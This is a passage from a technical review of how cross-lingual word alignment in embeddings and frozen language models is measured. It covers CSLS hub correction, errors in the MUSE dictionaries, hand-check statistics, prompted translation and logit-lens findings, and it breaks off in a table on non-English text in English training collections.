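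The training text also makes a large difference. On another English–Italian test, mapped vectors reached 44.9% when trained on the WaCky collection, which is mainly web text, and 63.7% when trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the text, and suspect that word use is similar across the Wikipedias of different languages. A fair baseline for a relearned Italian table would therefore be static vectors trained on the same Italian text.

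### Hubs and how to correct for them

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many words, while others are the nearest neighbour of none. If a hub is slightly closer to "dog" than the right translation is, the test records an error, even though the right translation may be much closer to "dog" than it usually is to other words.

Conneau and colleagues proposed a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

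CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where *r* is a word's mean cosine with its *K* nearest neighbours in the other language. They used *K* = 10 and found almost the same results with 5 and 50. The correction lowers the score of a candidate that is close to many words and raises the score of an isolated one.

Take a constructed example in which "dog" has *r* = 0.50. The Dutch word *hond* ("dog") has a cosine of 0.60 with it and an *r* of 0.45. The article *de* ("the") is a hub, with a cosine of 0.62 and an *r* of 0.60. By plain cosine, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is *de*. The CSLS scores are

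*hond*: 2 × 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.25

*de*: 2 × 0.62 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.14,

so *hond* comes first. The 0.50 for "dog" is the same in both lines and can't change their order. It matters only when an experimenter compares pairs with different English words, for example to keep the thousand most reliable ones.

CSLS raised P@1 for the mapped static embeddings by 2.1 to 7.2 points in all twelve directions that Conneau and colleagues tested. But it can also lower accuracy. Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2021), in *Improving the Lexical Ability of Pretrained Language Models*, tested the embedding layers of models that they had trained on English and a second language. When they used CSLS instead of plain cosine, P@5 fell from 29.8% to 16.1% for one English–Macedonian model and from 52.0% to 35.9% for the English–Albanian version. They don't explain the drop. The safest course is to report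 both scores and how often the most common answers appear. If one Dutch token is the nearest neighbour of 80 of the 1,500 English words, the table has a hub problem regardless of its P@1.

A dictionary score therefore depends on the retrieval method as well as the vectors. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction through Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019) used aligned vectors to build a translation system and extracted a dictionary from its translations. With the same vectors, this method scored 6 points higher on average than nearest neighbours and 4 points higher than CSLS. It produces a better dictionary, but the simpler methods are better for finding out what a frozen model contributed, because the translation system also uses a separate language model and could correct errors in the vectors.

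### What the dictionaries get wrong

Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, had fluent speakers go through the MUSE test dictionaries for German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. About a quarter of the pairs were proper names. The rest were mostly common nouns, and verbs made up only an eighth of the total.

Names are a poor test of translation because they have no meaning to translate, and scores for them vary widely. The English–German and English–Danish dictionaries share 279 name pairs. One alignment method matched 89% of these names correctly in German but only 51% in Danish, although it did about equally well on other words in the two languages. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suspected that the German Wikipedia, which is much larger than the Danish one, covers more of the people and places in the English Wikipedia. They tested this with German and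 English vectors trained on less similar texts. Precision on names fell from 83.0% to 37.6%, while precision on common nouns fell only from 69.0% to 64.0%.

For embedding relearning, names also make the three readings harder to tell apart. A model that has never seen Italian might place *Philadelphia* correctly because the name occurs in similar contexts across languages, or because the body learned a lot about Philadelphia from English text. A model that matched every name but no ordinary words could still reach a P@1 of about 25% on a MUSE-style test, thousands of times chance.

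The dictionaries also lack many correct answers. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues removed the names and compared two alignment methods, RCSLS and VecMap, on the remaining 1,125 English–Bulgarian test words. According to the dictionary, only RCSLS was right on 125 words and only VecMap on 50, which gave RCSLS a lead of 6.7 points. They then checked these answers by hand. In 54% of the 125 cases, VecMap had found a correct translation in a form that the dictionary didn't list, such as *шегата* ("the joke") instead of *шега* ("joke"). In another 19%, it had found an unlisted synonym or meaning. For "bench", the dictionary had *пейка* but not *скамейка*. The other 27% were real errors, such as the word for "train station" as a translation of "depot". Of the 50 apparent RCSLS errors, half were real.

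After these corrections, the lead is

(0.27 × 125 − 0.50 × 50) / 1,125 = 0.8%.

The 0.1% that Kementchedjhieva and colleagues give seems to be an arithmetic error, but they are still right that nearly all of a 6.7-point lead came from gaps in the dictionary. They also tried to fill the gaps automatically from tables of inflected forms, but this added only 240 Bulgarian forms and hardly changed the result.

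Forms missing from the dictionary are likely to distort tests of relearned embeddings too. An Italian adjective has up to four common forms, and the nearest neighbour of "permitted" in de Vries and Nissim's Italian table is the feminine *ammessa*. If a dictionary lists only the masculine *ammesso*, the test counts *ammessa* as an error. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, provide dictionaries that cover many more inflected forms, including rare ones. They could test forms absent from the training data for their static vectors, because their method can build a vector for a new word from its letter sequences. A relearned embedding table can only combine the vectors of the word's tokens.

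The MUSE dictionaries are still widely used. *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) describes them as a common gold standard but notes that they contain wrong translations because nobody compiled them by hand.

Word frequency can also inflate a score. Rare tokens get little training, and Conneau and colleagues found that rare words are harder to align. A test that uses mostly common words is therefore a poor measure of the rest of the vocabulary. If a table has correct neighbours for 90% of its 5,000 most frequent tokens and 40% of the other 25,000, a test on only the frequent tokens would give 90%, although the figure for the whole table is 48%.

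Some words have no single vector because the tokenizer splits them into pieces. The experimenter can leave these words out, which again favours common words, or average the vectors of their pieces, as Chronopoulou and colleagues did. Averaging misses any meaning that the model adds in its layers. GPT-2's vocabulary also has separate entries for many words with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, so "finally" has several vectors, which may have different neighbours. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which of them counts.

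Splitting the two languages into tokens differently can affect the training itself. Lee (2021), in *Decipherment-Aware Multilingual Learning in Jointly Trained Language Models*, trained models on English and on a copy of English with every token renamed, so that "cat" became "::cat". This gives a perfect dictionary, in which every token has exactly one correct translation. Matching became harder when the copy had a vocabulary of 500, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens instead of the original's 2,000, although the text was the same. A Dutch table with many short pieces may therefore score worse than an Italian one for reasons unrelated to the languages.

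### Scores with one side held fixed

Training new vectors against fixed English ones can produce high dictionary scores even without a transformer. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Offline Mapping*, did this with skip-gram, which learns static embeddings by training each word's vector to predict the words around it. Skip-gram uses one table of vectors for words and another for the words in their context. Ormazabal and colleagues trained both tables for English, froze them, and then trained vectors for another language with a small starting dictionary. If *perro* ("dog") occurs near *gato* in Spanish text and the dictionary translates *gato* as "cat", the vector for *perro* has to predict the frozen English context vector for "cat". This moves it towards the vectors of English words that occur near "cat", such as "dog". During training, the method repeatedly replaces the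 dictionary with a new one made from the current vectors.

The table compares their P@1 for translation into English with that of the mapped embeddings of Conneau and colleagues.

| Language | Mapped, plain cosine (%) | Mapped, CSLS (%) | Trained against fixed English, CSLS (%) | Same, without identical words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| French | 76.1 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 81.4 |
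| German | 67.7 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| Russian | 58.2 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

The two studies prepared their texts differently, so small differences between the columns may not be due to the methods. In Ormazabal and colleagues' own comparison, which covered six languages in both directions, their method averaged 67.5% and the best mapping method, VecMap, averaged 65.1%.

More than half of that lead came from words spelled the same in both languages. Without them, it shrank from 2.4 points to 1.1. Ormazabal and colleagues looked at 95 Spanish words that only one of the two methods had translated correctly. Their method had returned the Spanish word unchanged for about half of them, while VecMap had done so for only 4%. This surprised them, because the version they examined has no information about spelling. Many of these unchanged words were names, such as *Philadelphia*, for which VecMap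 gave "Pittsburgh". Others were English words such as "pink", which appears in Spanish text as part of "Pink Floyd".

The starting dictionary was essential. When it contained only numerals, the basic method averaged 2.6%. Repeatedly making new dictionaries raised the average to 53.9%, and restarting the training with the improved dictionary raised it to 61.0%. For Chinese, where the numerals supplied only 244 entries, the method failed completely. Fixed English vectors alone are therefore not enough to put *perro* next to "dog". This method also needs a dictionary to connect the Spanish words to the English vectors. In embedding relearning, only the frozen body could make that connection.

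Dictionary tests also work on the embeddings of ordinary pretrained models. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) used 5,000 word pairs to fit maps between separate BERT models for English, German, Finnish and other languages. On 2,000 other pairs, the embedding layers of the English and German models had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.310, so their P@1 was at most 31%. The score rose to 0.400 at the third layer and fell to 0.287 at the last. For English and Finnish, it was 0.309 at the embedding layer, 0.369 at the fourth layer and 0.192 at the last. Averaging several layers worked better still, but static fastText vectors did better overall.

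In BERT, information about a word's meaning is spread over the embedding layer and several layers above it. The same may be true of a model with a relearned vocabulary, so its new vectors could do badly in a dictionary test even if *cane* and "dog" have similar hidden states a few layers later.

The bilingual models of Chronopoulou and colleagues didn't need a map because each had learned both languages together. In the simplest version, P@5 was 43.0% for English and Albanian but only 6.3% for English and Macedonian. Albanian uses the Latin alphabet and shares many tokens with English, while Macedonian uses Cyrillic. Shared tokens have the same vector in both languages, so they probably helped align the other words and may also have provided some easy hits.

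Gheini, Ren and May (2021), in *Cross-Attention is All You Need*, come closer to a dictionary score for a frozen body, though they used a translation model. In such a model, an encoder processes the original sentence, a decoder generates the translation, and cross-attention layers pass information from the encoder to the decoder. They took a French-to-English model, replaced its French vocabulary with 8,000 German tokens, and gave the new tokens random starting vectors. They then trained these vectors and the cross-attention on about 197,000 German sentences with English translations, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

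The MUSE German–French dictionary contained 2,025 of the German tokens. For 55% of these, the nearest French vector by plain cosine was a listed translation. When Gheini and colleagues also trained the whole body, using the same sentences, the figure was only 19.7%, even though that model translated slightly better. The German vectors trained with a frozen body had to work with an encoder already fitted to French, so many of them ended up where the French ones had been. Training the body too let the encoder adapt to the German vectors wherever they were.

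This is good evidence that freezing the body encourages alignment. It is much weaker evidence about relearning embeddings from text in one language, because every German sentence came with an English translation. *Hund* and *chien* both had to help produce "dog", and that alone could have brought their embeddings together. Lee describes using a frozen English body to decipher another text without translations. He reports a perfect match between individual characters but gives no detailed results, and matching a few dozen characters is far easier than matching thousands of words.

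Gheini and colleagues also checked 40 of the German words with an automatic translator. About 80% had a correct French neighbour, compared with 55% according to the dictionary. With 40 words, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, still well above 55%. For the fully trained model, about 30% had a correct neighbour by the same check. The dictionary understated the alignment in both models, but the same model was better aligned by either measure.

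### The hand check of GPT-2's new vocabularies

De Vries and Nissim checked their relearned embeddings only by hand. They took random English tokens, looked up the closest Italian and Dutch tokens, and judged 200 of the resulting pairs. They counted 85% of the Italian pairs and 89% of the Dutch pairs as correct. They don't make clear whether they judged 200 pairs for each language or 200 altogether.

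If there were 200 for each, the usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

which gives 80% to 90% for Italian and 85% to 93% for Dutch. The difference between the two languages is 4 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 10.6. A difference of this size could easily be due to the choice of tokens, so the check doesn't show that Dutch aligns better with English than Italian does. De Vries and Nissim make a similar point and call for a more thorough study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points, they would have needed about 1,100 tokens per language. If the 200 pairs were split evenly between the languages, the intervals are wider still, at roughly 78% to 92% and 83% to 95%.

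Even the lower ends of these intervals are far above what chance could produce, so the alignment that the three interpretations are meant to explain is real.

It is harder to tell how strict the judges were. De Vries and Nissim judged the pairs themselves, knowing where the pairs came from and what result would be interesting. They also accepted pieces of words if the meaning fitted. Their examples include clear translations, such as "while" with *mentre* and *terwijl*. But "musicians" is paired with the Italian fragment *composi*, apparently the beginning of a word for "composers", and with the Dutch *artiesten* ("artists"). A lenient judge might accept both of these pairings, which a strict one would reject. The 85% is therefore not comparable with the P@1 of 77.4% for mapped Spanish vectors.

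### How to make a hand check more reliable

A better check would sort the vocabulary by frequency, divide it into, for example, five bands, and randomly sample 300 tokens from each. The margin of error for a band with 85% correct pairs would then be about 4 percentage points. The experimenter can report how accuracy changes with frequency and calculate an average weighted by band size. A second average, weighted by how often the tokens occur in text, would show what share of an ordinary page is well-matched words.

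The judges need fixed categories more detailed than "correct" and "wrong" before they see any pairs. Useful categories are exact translations, other forms of the same word, fragments that fit only as part of a word, and related words such as *artiesten* for "musicians". Names and identical spellings need their own category. Readers can then work out both a strict and a lenient score. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues gave their annotators rules of this kind. In an English–Spanish dictionary, "tea" paired with "tea" counted as part of a name, because the Spanish word is *té*, but "rugby" paired with "rugby" counted as a normal translation, because Spanish has borrowed the word. Each annotator judged more than 2,000 pairs, and the annotation took a little over 40 hours in total, so a check of 1,500 tokens is feasible for a small team.

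At least two bilingual judges should rate every pair independently, without knowing whether it comes from the relearned table, a mapped static baseline or a random shuffle. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. If each of them accepts 85% of the pairs, they will agree on 74.5% by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. If the judges agree on 90% of the pairs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61, which is decent but leaves a good deal of disagreement.

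Shuffled pairs show whether the judges are too lenient. If they accept 4% of shuffled pairs, they have probably accepted some wrong translations in the real sample too. Most shuffled pairs are easy to reject, such as "dog" with *belasting* ("tax"), so the sample should also include some near misses, such as "dog" with *kat* ("cat"). An embedding table that has learned only broad topics will produce this kind of error.

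### Good neighbours that the model cannot use

Even a perfect hand check would measure only where the vectors lie relative to one another, and good positions don't guarantee that a model can compute with them well. On Chinese, Ormazabal and colleagues' vectors did better than those of a rival mapping method in the dictionary test, but clearly worse on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task. Gheini and colleagues had more success when they put their German vectors into a French–Spanish model that had never processed German. Its translations into Spanish scored 9.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A model trained from scratch on 50,000 German–Spanish sentence pairs scored 7.2, and one trained on 100,000 scored 12.0.

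De Vries and Nissim found a much more extreme mismatch when they moved their relearned vectors from the small GPT-2 to the medium one. The two models share an English vocabulary, so they had about 50,000 exact pairs for fitting a map from the small model's space to the medium model's. They fitted an orthogonal map and an unrestricted least-squares map, and applied each to the Italian and Dutch vectors. They also tried giving each Italian or Dutch token the medium model's vector for the English token closest to it in the small model, or a weighted sum of the vectors for the ten closest.

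They compared each token's 1,000 nearest English neighbours before and after the move to see whether the neighbours had stayed the same. They also measured perplexity without any further training.

| Method | Neighbours kept, Italian | Perplexity, Italian | Neighbours kept, Dutch | Perplexity, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal map | 0.61 | 8.12 trillion | 0.61 | 5.02 trillion |
| Least-squares map | 0.56 | 364 | 0.56 | 294 |
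| Closest English token | 0.37 | 2,764 | 0.36 | 1,102 |
| Ten closest English tokens | 0.37 | 20,716 | 0.35 | 11,872 |

The orthogonal map preserved the neighbours best but had by far the worst perplexity, in the trillions. A model that gave all 30,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of only 30,000, so with this map the model was giving almost no probability to the tokens that actually came next. Copying the vector of the closest English token disturbed the neighbours much more, but the model could make some use of the resulting embeddings.

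Vector length may be part of the reason. Cosine similarity ignores it, but the output layer computes dot products, which grow with length. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 8, making the first 7.4 times as likely as the second. If both tokens' vectors were twice as long, the scores would be 20 and 16, and the first would be 55 times as likely. Least squares can adjust lengths to suit the medium model, but the orthogonal map can't. De Vries and Nissim didn't test this explanation. Vectors that point in slightly wrong directions could also cause errors as they pass through 24 layers.

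One pass through the Dutch training text, with the body frozen, was enough to repair the damage. Perplexity was then 52.7 for the vectors from the orthogonal map and 47.6 for those from least squares. The orthogonal map had therefore preserved much of the information in the small model's vectors, but in a form that the medium model could not use at first. A dictionary test based on cosine would have missed this because it scores vectors only by their neighbours.

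## Reading translations out of a model without training it

When researchers train new vectors to test a model, the vectors may learn which words translate each other during the test. Keeping the model's parameters frozen and training nothing else removes that possibility. If a frozen model translates "dog" into Italian as *cane*, the answer came from its existing parameters or from the text of the prompt, which is short enough to check.

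Reading translations out of a frozen model works only if the model has already learned something of the second language, so these tests mostly use models trained on many languages. Such a model may have stored "dog" and the Italian *cane* as a pair, or it may process the two words alike because of shared structure. A correct answer is consistent with either explanation, and the tests rule out only the possibility that the model learned the translation during the test.

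Some of these methods also use outside translations, by fitting a map with a dictionary. In a space of 768 dimensions, an orthogonal map has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, far fewer than the 23 million in a relearned vocabulary but still enough for the map to learn part of the matching.

### Asking for a translation

The most direct test is to prompt the model for a translation. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They gave it *The word 'dog' in Italian is:* followed by a masked token, and took the most probable token as the translation. Nobody had trained the model to translate, although its training text may have included some translations.

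The test words came from NorthEuraLex, a database that gives 1,016 words in 107 languages. Gonen and colleagues translated from English into eleven of these. A mask can hold only one token, so they dropped every pair in which either word needed more. This left 2,851 pairs across the eleven languages, about a quarter of what the list could have supplied, including 452 for Spanish, 158 for Hebrew and 42 for Korean. With 42 pairs, a score of 45% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 60%. The restriction also favours common words, which are easier to translate.

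Gonen and colleagues compared the template with two methods that use only the embedding table. One takes the nearest neighbours of the English word. The other, the analogy method, first shifts the English word's vector towards the target language.

| Method | Correct at rank 1 (%) | In the top 10 (%) | In the top 100 (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 3.6 | 24.4 | 57.5 | 4,303 |
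| Analogy | 10.5 | 46.3 | 73.7 | 2,458 |
| Template | 44.9 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 243 |

Multilingual BERT gave the right translation almost half the time when prompted with a template, whereas a nearest-neighbour search found almost none. The comparison is a little unfair to the nearest-neighbour search, which seems to have covered the whole vocabulary. If the test called for German and the nearest token was the Spanish *madre* ("mother"), that counted as an error. The template names the target language, and a dictionary test like those described earlier would have searched only German tokens.

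Gonen and colleagues also report template accuracies of 11.3% for nouns, 10.5% for adjectives and 3.9% for verbs. These figures can't be right. The three groups make up 2,451 of the 2,851 pairs, so even a perfect score on the other words would give only 23% overall, which is below the reported template accuracy. The figures fit the analogy method almost exactly and probably belong to it.

The wording of the question matters a great deal, so it is the first thing to suspect when a model fails to answer. Of the seven templates tried, three failed completely, including *How do you say 'dog' in Italian?* and *The translation of the word 'dog' into Italian is*. The second of these hardly differs from the most successful template.

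### Asking larger models

In *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023) call the single-token method "theoretically flawed" because it can't produce a word of two or more tokens. They instead tested 18 models, with 0.3 to 13 billion parameters, that generate text token by token and can therefore produce words of any length. For each model, they searched for the best prompt wording on German and French, then used it for all other languages. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing a wording that happens to suit the test.

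The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged a P@1 of 48.7% across the 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian. The mapping method VecMap reached 46.6% without a dictionary. LLaMA-13B's score rose to 60.2% when the prompt also contained five example translations.

The examples never included the test word, so the model couldn't copy the answer. But Li and colleagues chose example words similar to the test word, which gave the model hints. For the Croatian *gušter* ("lizard"), the examples were five other animals, which suggested that the answer was also an animal. Five random examples still raised the score to 56.9%, so most of the gain didn't depend on hints about the topic. The examples probably helped by making the task clearer. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the 48.7% score had understated what it could translate.

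LLaMA-13B did worse on languages with less training text. From Bulgarian to Hungarian it scored 23.6% without examples, compared with 39.2% for VecMap.

Those models are now old. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) extended the test to 2,746 languages with six open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its scoring accepted inflected forms and, for answers in English, synonyms, but some correct answers were still marked wrong because of gaps in the word lists. The best predictors of the score were whether the model was translating into or out of English, whether its developers had intended it to support the language, and how much text exists in that language.

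Translation into English was easier than translation out of it, so a model may fail to produce a word that it can translate into English. In one example, a model had to give the Basque for "win" in a sentence about tennis and answered *ganar*, which is Spanish for "win". A test that goes only from English to Basque would have missed that the model had the right meaning.

Scores were generally higher when the prompt included a sentence containing the word, although the two versions of the test used different word lists. Chang and Bafna also found that a language's word score correlates closely with its sentence translation quality (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it). Sentence tests are therefore a fair guide to how well much larger models would translate single words.

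*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next best model on the latter, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, scored 43.7. Errors can accumulate over several translations, so a low score doesn't mean that a model lacks most of the words. But a model that preserves the meaning through several languages must have most of their common words, so by 2026 the best models would probably do very well on a list like NorthEuraLex in any major language.

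### Reading the embedding table

Prompting a model for a translation uses the whole network, so a correct answer doesn't show where in the network the translation came from. Researchers can examine the embedding table separately, and its contents vary between models.

Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, compared the input embeddings of two multilingual models, XLM-R (the 3.5-billion-parameter version) and mT5 (the 3.7-billion-parameter version). They trained a linear classifier to predict a token's writing system from its embedding, and it was right 99.2% of the time for XLM-R and 93.3% for mT5. A token's 50 nearest neighbours came from an average of 1.64 categories (writing systems, plus a few others such as numbers) in XLM-R and 7.61 in mT5.

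Many of the mT5 neighbours are translations. For the Swedish *när* ("when"), they include "when", the Spanish *cuando* and the French *quand*. In XLM-R, the neighbours of *när* are mostly other Swedish words, such as *där* ("where") and *eftersom* ("since"). The mT5 list also contains "near" and the Icelandic *nær* ("closer"), which look like *när* but mean something else, so spelling also seems to affect which tokens are neighbours. About 40% of mT5's tokens appear in the MUSE dictionaries, which would be enough for a dictionary test, but Wen-Yi and Mimno didn't run one. They call their work descriptive and don't try to explain why the two models differ.

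It would be a mistake to conclude that XLM-R's table has no translations in it. A strong signal for the language can hide them. Suppose the first two numbers of a vector stand for meaning and the third for the writing system, with these values:

- "dog" (1, 0, 5) and "cat" (0, 1, 5)
- *собака* ("dog") (1, 0, −5) and *кошка* ("cat") (0, 1, −5)

The cosine of "dog" with "cat" is 25/26, or 0.96, and its cosine with *собака* is −24/26, or −0.92. The nearest neighbour of "dog" is therefore "cat", even though the meaning part of *собака* is identical to that of "dog". If the search includes only Russian words, *собака* comes first, because *кошка* has a lower cosine with "dog", −0.96. Removing the third number makes the cosine of "dog" 1 with *собака* and 0 with both words for "cat".

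Real embeddings have no single number for the language, so Gonen and colleagues had to find the directions that carry it in multilingual BERT. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the language of a token from its vector, and then removed the directions that the classifier had used. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the step is

x′ = x − (w · x)w,

which leaves nothing of *x* along *w*. A new classifier may still find the language in what remains, so they trained another, removed its directions as well, and went through 20 rounds in total. The sum of everything removed is the language component, and the rest is the meaning component. They did this for the embedding table and for the last hidden states, with text in 15 languages.

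The classifiers learned only which language each token came from, so they could not have added any translations.

Gonen and colleagues removed the language component from the hidden states of English sentences and from the output embeddings, then had the model predict tokens. The share of English words among the top 50 predictions fell from 76.7% to 32.5%. The predictions stayed about as close in meaning to the original word (average cosine 0.438, compared with 0.471 before). For "mother", words for "mother" in Russian, Polish and Greek replaced "father", "native" and "Mary" in the top ten.

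The analogy method relies on the same idea. It averages the vectors of many random tokens from one language, so that their different meanings roughly cancel out and the language remains. To translate "dog" into Italian, it subtracts the English average from the vector for "dog", adds the Italian one, and looks for the nearest token. The method was correct 10.5% of the time, three times as often as the plain nearest neighbour but far less often than the template.

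Gonen and colleagues conclude from this gap that most of the translation information in multilingual BERT is not linear, meaning that no fixed shift or matrix applied to the vectors will recover it. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tried one shift per language, on the embedding table, while the template used all 12 layers. A fitted linear map might have done better than the shift. Vulić and colleagues did fit maps, and their results give the conclusion some support: vectors from multilingual BERT scored far below those from BERT models trained on one language each. But the multilingual vectors also scored lower on tests within one language, so the map may not be the reason for the low scores.

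### Comparing hidden states layer by layer

Adding a fixed vector to move from one language to another works much better higher up in the same model. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) gave multilingual BERT 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, one at a time. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector. They then added the average difference between the German vectors and their English counterparts to each English vector, and looked for the German sentence with the closest vector. In all but the lowest layers, that sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. Accuracy dropped again in the last few layers. They suggest this may be because the model needs language-specific information there to predict the missing word.

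Although they used translated pairs, the pairing doesn't affect the shift. The average of the differences between paired vectors is the same as the difference between the two averages:

(1/M) Σ (dᵢ − eᵢ) = (1/M) Σ dᵢ − (1/M) Σ eᵢ,

where *eᵢ* and *dᵢ* are the English and German vectors and *M* is the number of pairs. Shuffling the German sentences would have given the same shift, so it contains no information about which sentence translates which. That makes this a cleaner test than one with a fitted map. It is also an easier one than word translation, because a sentence with a name, a year and a few distinctive nouns is hard to confuse with 4,999 others.

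Single words are harder because a model computes a different hidden state for "dog" in every sentence. Vulić and colleagues compared giving the model each word alone with averaging the word's hidden states over 10 or 100 sentences. Using sentences helped only a little; for English and Finnish, ten sentences raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.486 to 0.503. The choice of layers mattered much more. With words alone, averaging the lower layers up to the sixth gave 0.432 across all language pairs, nearly twice the 0.230 from averaging the top six.

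As in the dictionary test described earlier, these scores depended on a map fitted between separate BERT models. The models arranged words similarly, so a map fitted on some words also worked for others, but neither model contained the link between "dog" and the Finnish *koira*.

Vulić and colleagues also measured the similarity of the arrangements without fitting anything. They put the vectors of 7,000 words in the rows of a matrix *X* and those of their translations in the same rows of *Y*, and computed

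CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

This score, called centered kernel alignment, doesn't change if either space is rotated. It was clearly higher for English words and their Russian translations than for random pairs. It peaked in layers 5 to 8, while the best dictionary scores came from layers 1 to 5. The layers where two languages are arranged most alike therefore differ somewhat from the layers that are best for finding individual words.

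When such a test fails, one can train the model a little and try again. *Probing Cross-Lingual Lexical Knowledge from Multilingual Sentence Encoders* (2022) did this with several multilingual models, using 1,000 to 5,000 word pairs. P@1 on other words rose by about 10 points. The paper describes this as exposing knowledge the models already had. That may be right, since a few thousand pairs can't teach a model the translations of words they don't contain. But the training changed the parameters, so it may have taught the models something general, such as to ignore the language of a word. Testing a frozen model avoids this problem.

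More recent models show the same pattern across their layers. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 997 sentences in 35 languages. They averaged each sentence's hidden states and used the result to look for its translation among the sentences of another language, for all 1,190 ordered language pairs. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where it still averaged less than 50%. For languages with little text, it was less than half of that average.

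*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar result with a different measure, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of translated sentences minus the average for unrelated sentences. The subtraction is useful because hidden states can be similar whatever the text is about. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

A fitted map retrieves translations well from the middle layers, even when the two languages come from different models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on one language and fitted an orthogonal map at each layer. Retrieval peaked in layers 6 to 8 of 12, with a P@1 of 98.1% from English to French, 97.7% to Chinese and 92.2% to Arabic. These figures pool training and test items, so they are hard to compare with scores on unseen words alone. They are still about twice what Liu and Niehues found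 inside single multilingual models without a map. A low score without a map may therefore simply mean that the two languages occupy different parts of the space.

### The right meaning in the wrong language

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, combined asking with reading hidden states. They prompted Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, both with 8 billion parameters, to translate 400 everyday concepts from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. While the model worked on its answer, they converted the hidden states of the last ten layers into words with a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's own output layer too early:

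pᵢ = softmax(U norm(hᵢ)),

where *hᵢ* is the hidden state after layer *i*, *U* is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The lens has no trained parts, so it can't learn any translations.

The intermediate words were often correct translations into a language other than the one requested, most often English. For example, when Llama 3.1 translated the Spanish *gato* into Nepali, "cat" might appear a few layers before the end. In Llama 3.1, 91.6% of the correct final answers had first appeared in another language, as had 92.6% in Aya 23. The models switched to the requested language in about the last four layers. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya 23. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages.

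This lets us divide the errors into two kinds. If a model translates 35 of 100 words correctly but has the right meaning at some earlier layer for 74, then 39 of the 65 errors (60%) come from failing to put the meaning into the requested language, and the other 26 come from never reaching the right meaning. For Llama 3.1, final accuracy averaged 35.0%, and failures of the first kind made up 59.4% of the errors. For translation from Spanish to Marathi, they made up 91.1%.

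The method probably overstates this share somewhat, because it counts an intermediate answer that is right in any layer and in any language except the source, but checks the final answer only once, in one language. Still, a model is unlikely to produce the English for *gato* by chance, even in ten attempts.

Bafna and colleagues also tried the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on four language pairs. It had the right meaning about as often as the small model but expressed it in the requested language more often. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) found a similarly late change in Qwen3.5 when the model summarised a text in another language. In the 9-billion-parameter version, signs of the target language first appeared around layer 20 and increased sharply at layer 29. Chinese, which is prominent in Qwen's training data, appeared much earlier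 than the other languages.

If the logit lens finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that the output layer can't convert into words. The middle layers, where sentence retrieval works best, were not trained to feed the output layer directly. A failure is more informative when a comparable test succeeds. In Aya 23, the right meaning appeared at some layer 84.6% of the time for Spanish words but only 25.3% of the time for Telugu words. The final answers for Telugu were poor even when the target was French. The prompt and the lens both worked for Spanish, so the most likely explanation is that Aya 23 hadn't learned most of the Telugu words.

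## Whether the model had already seen the second language

Stored translations can explain GPT-2's correct Dutch neighbours only if its training text contained some Dutch. Developers usually call a model English because they tried to collect only English text, but few check how much text in other languages remained.

### Foreign text in English collections

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for non-English text in six collections used to train English models. They ran Facebook's fastText language classifier on every line and counted a line as non-English if another language scored above 0.6. For C4, the largest collection, they classified the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and extrapolated.

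| Collection | Size (GB) | Non-English tokens | Italian | Dutch |
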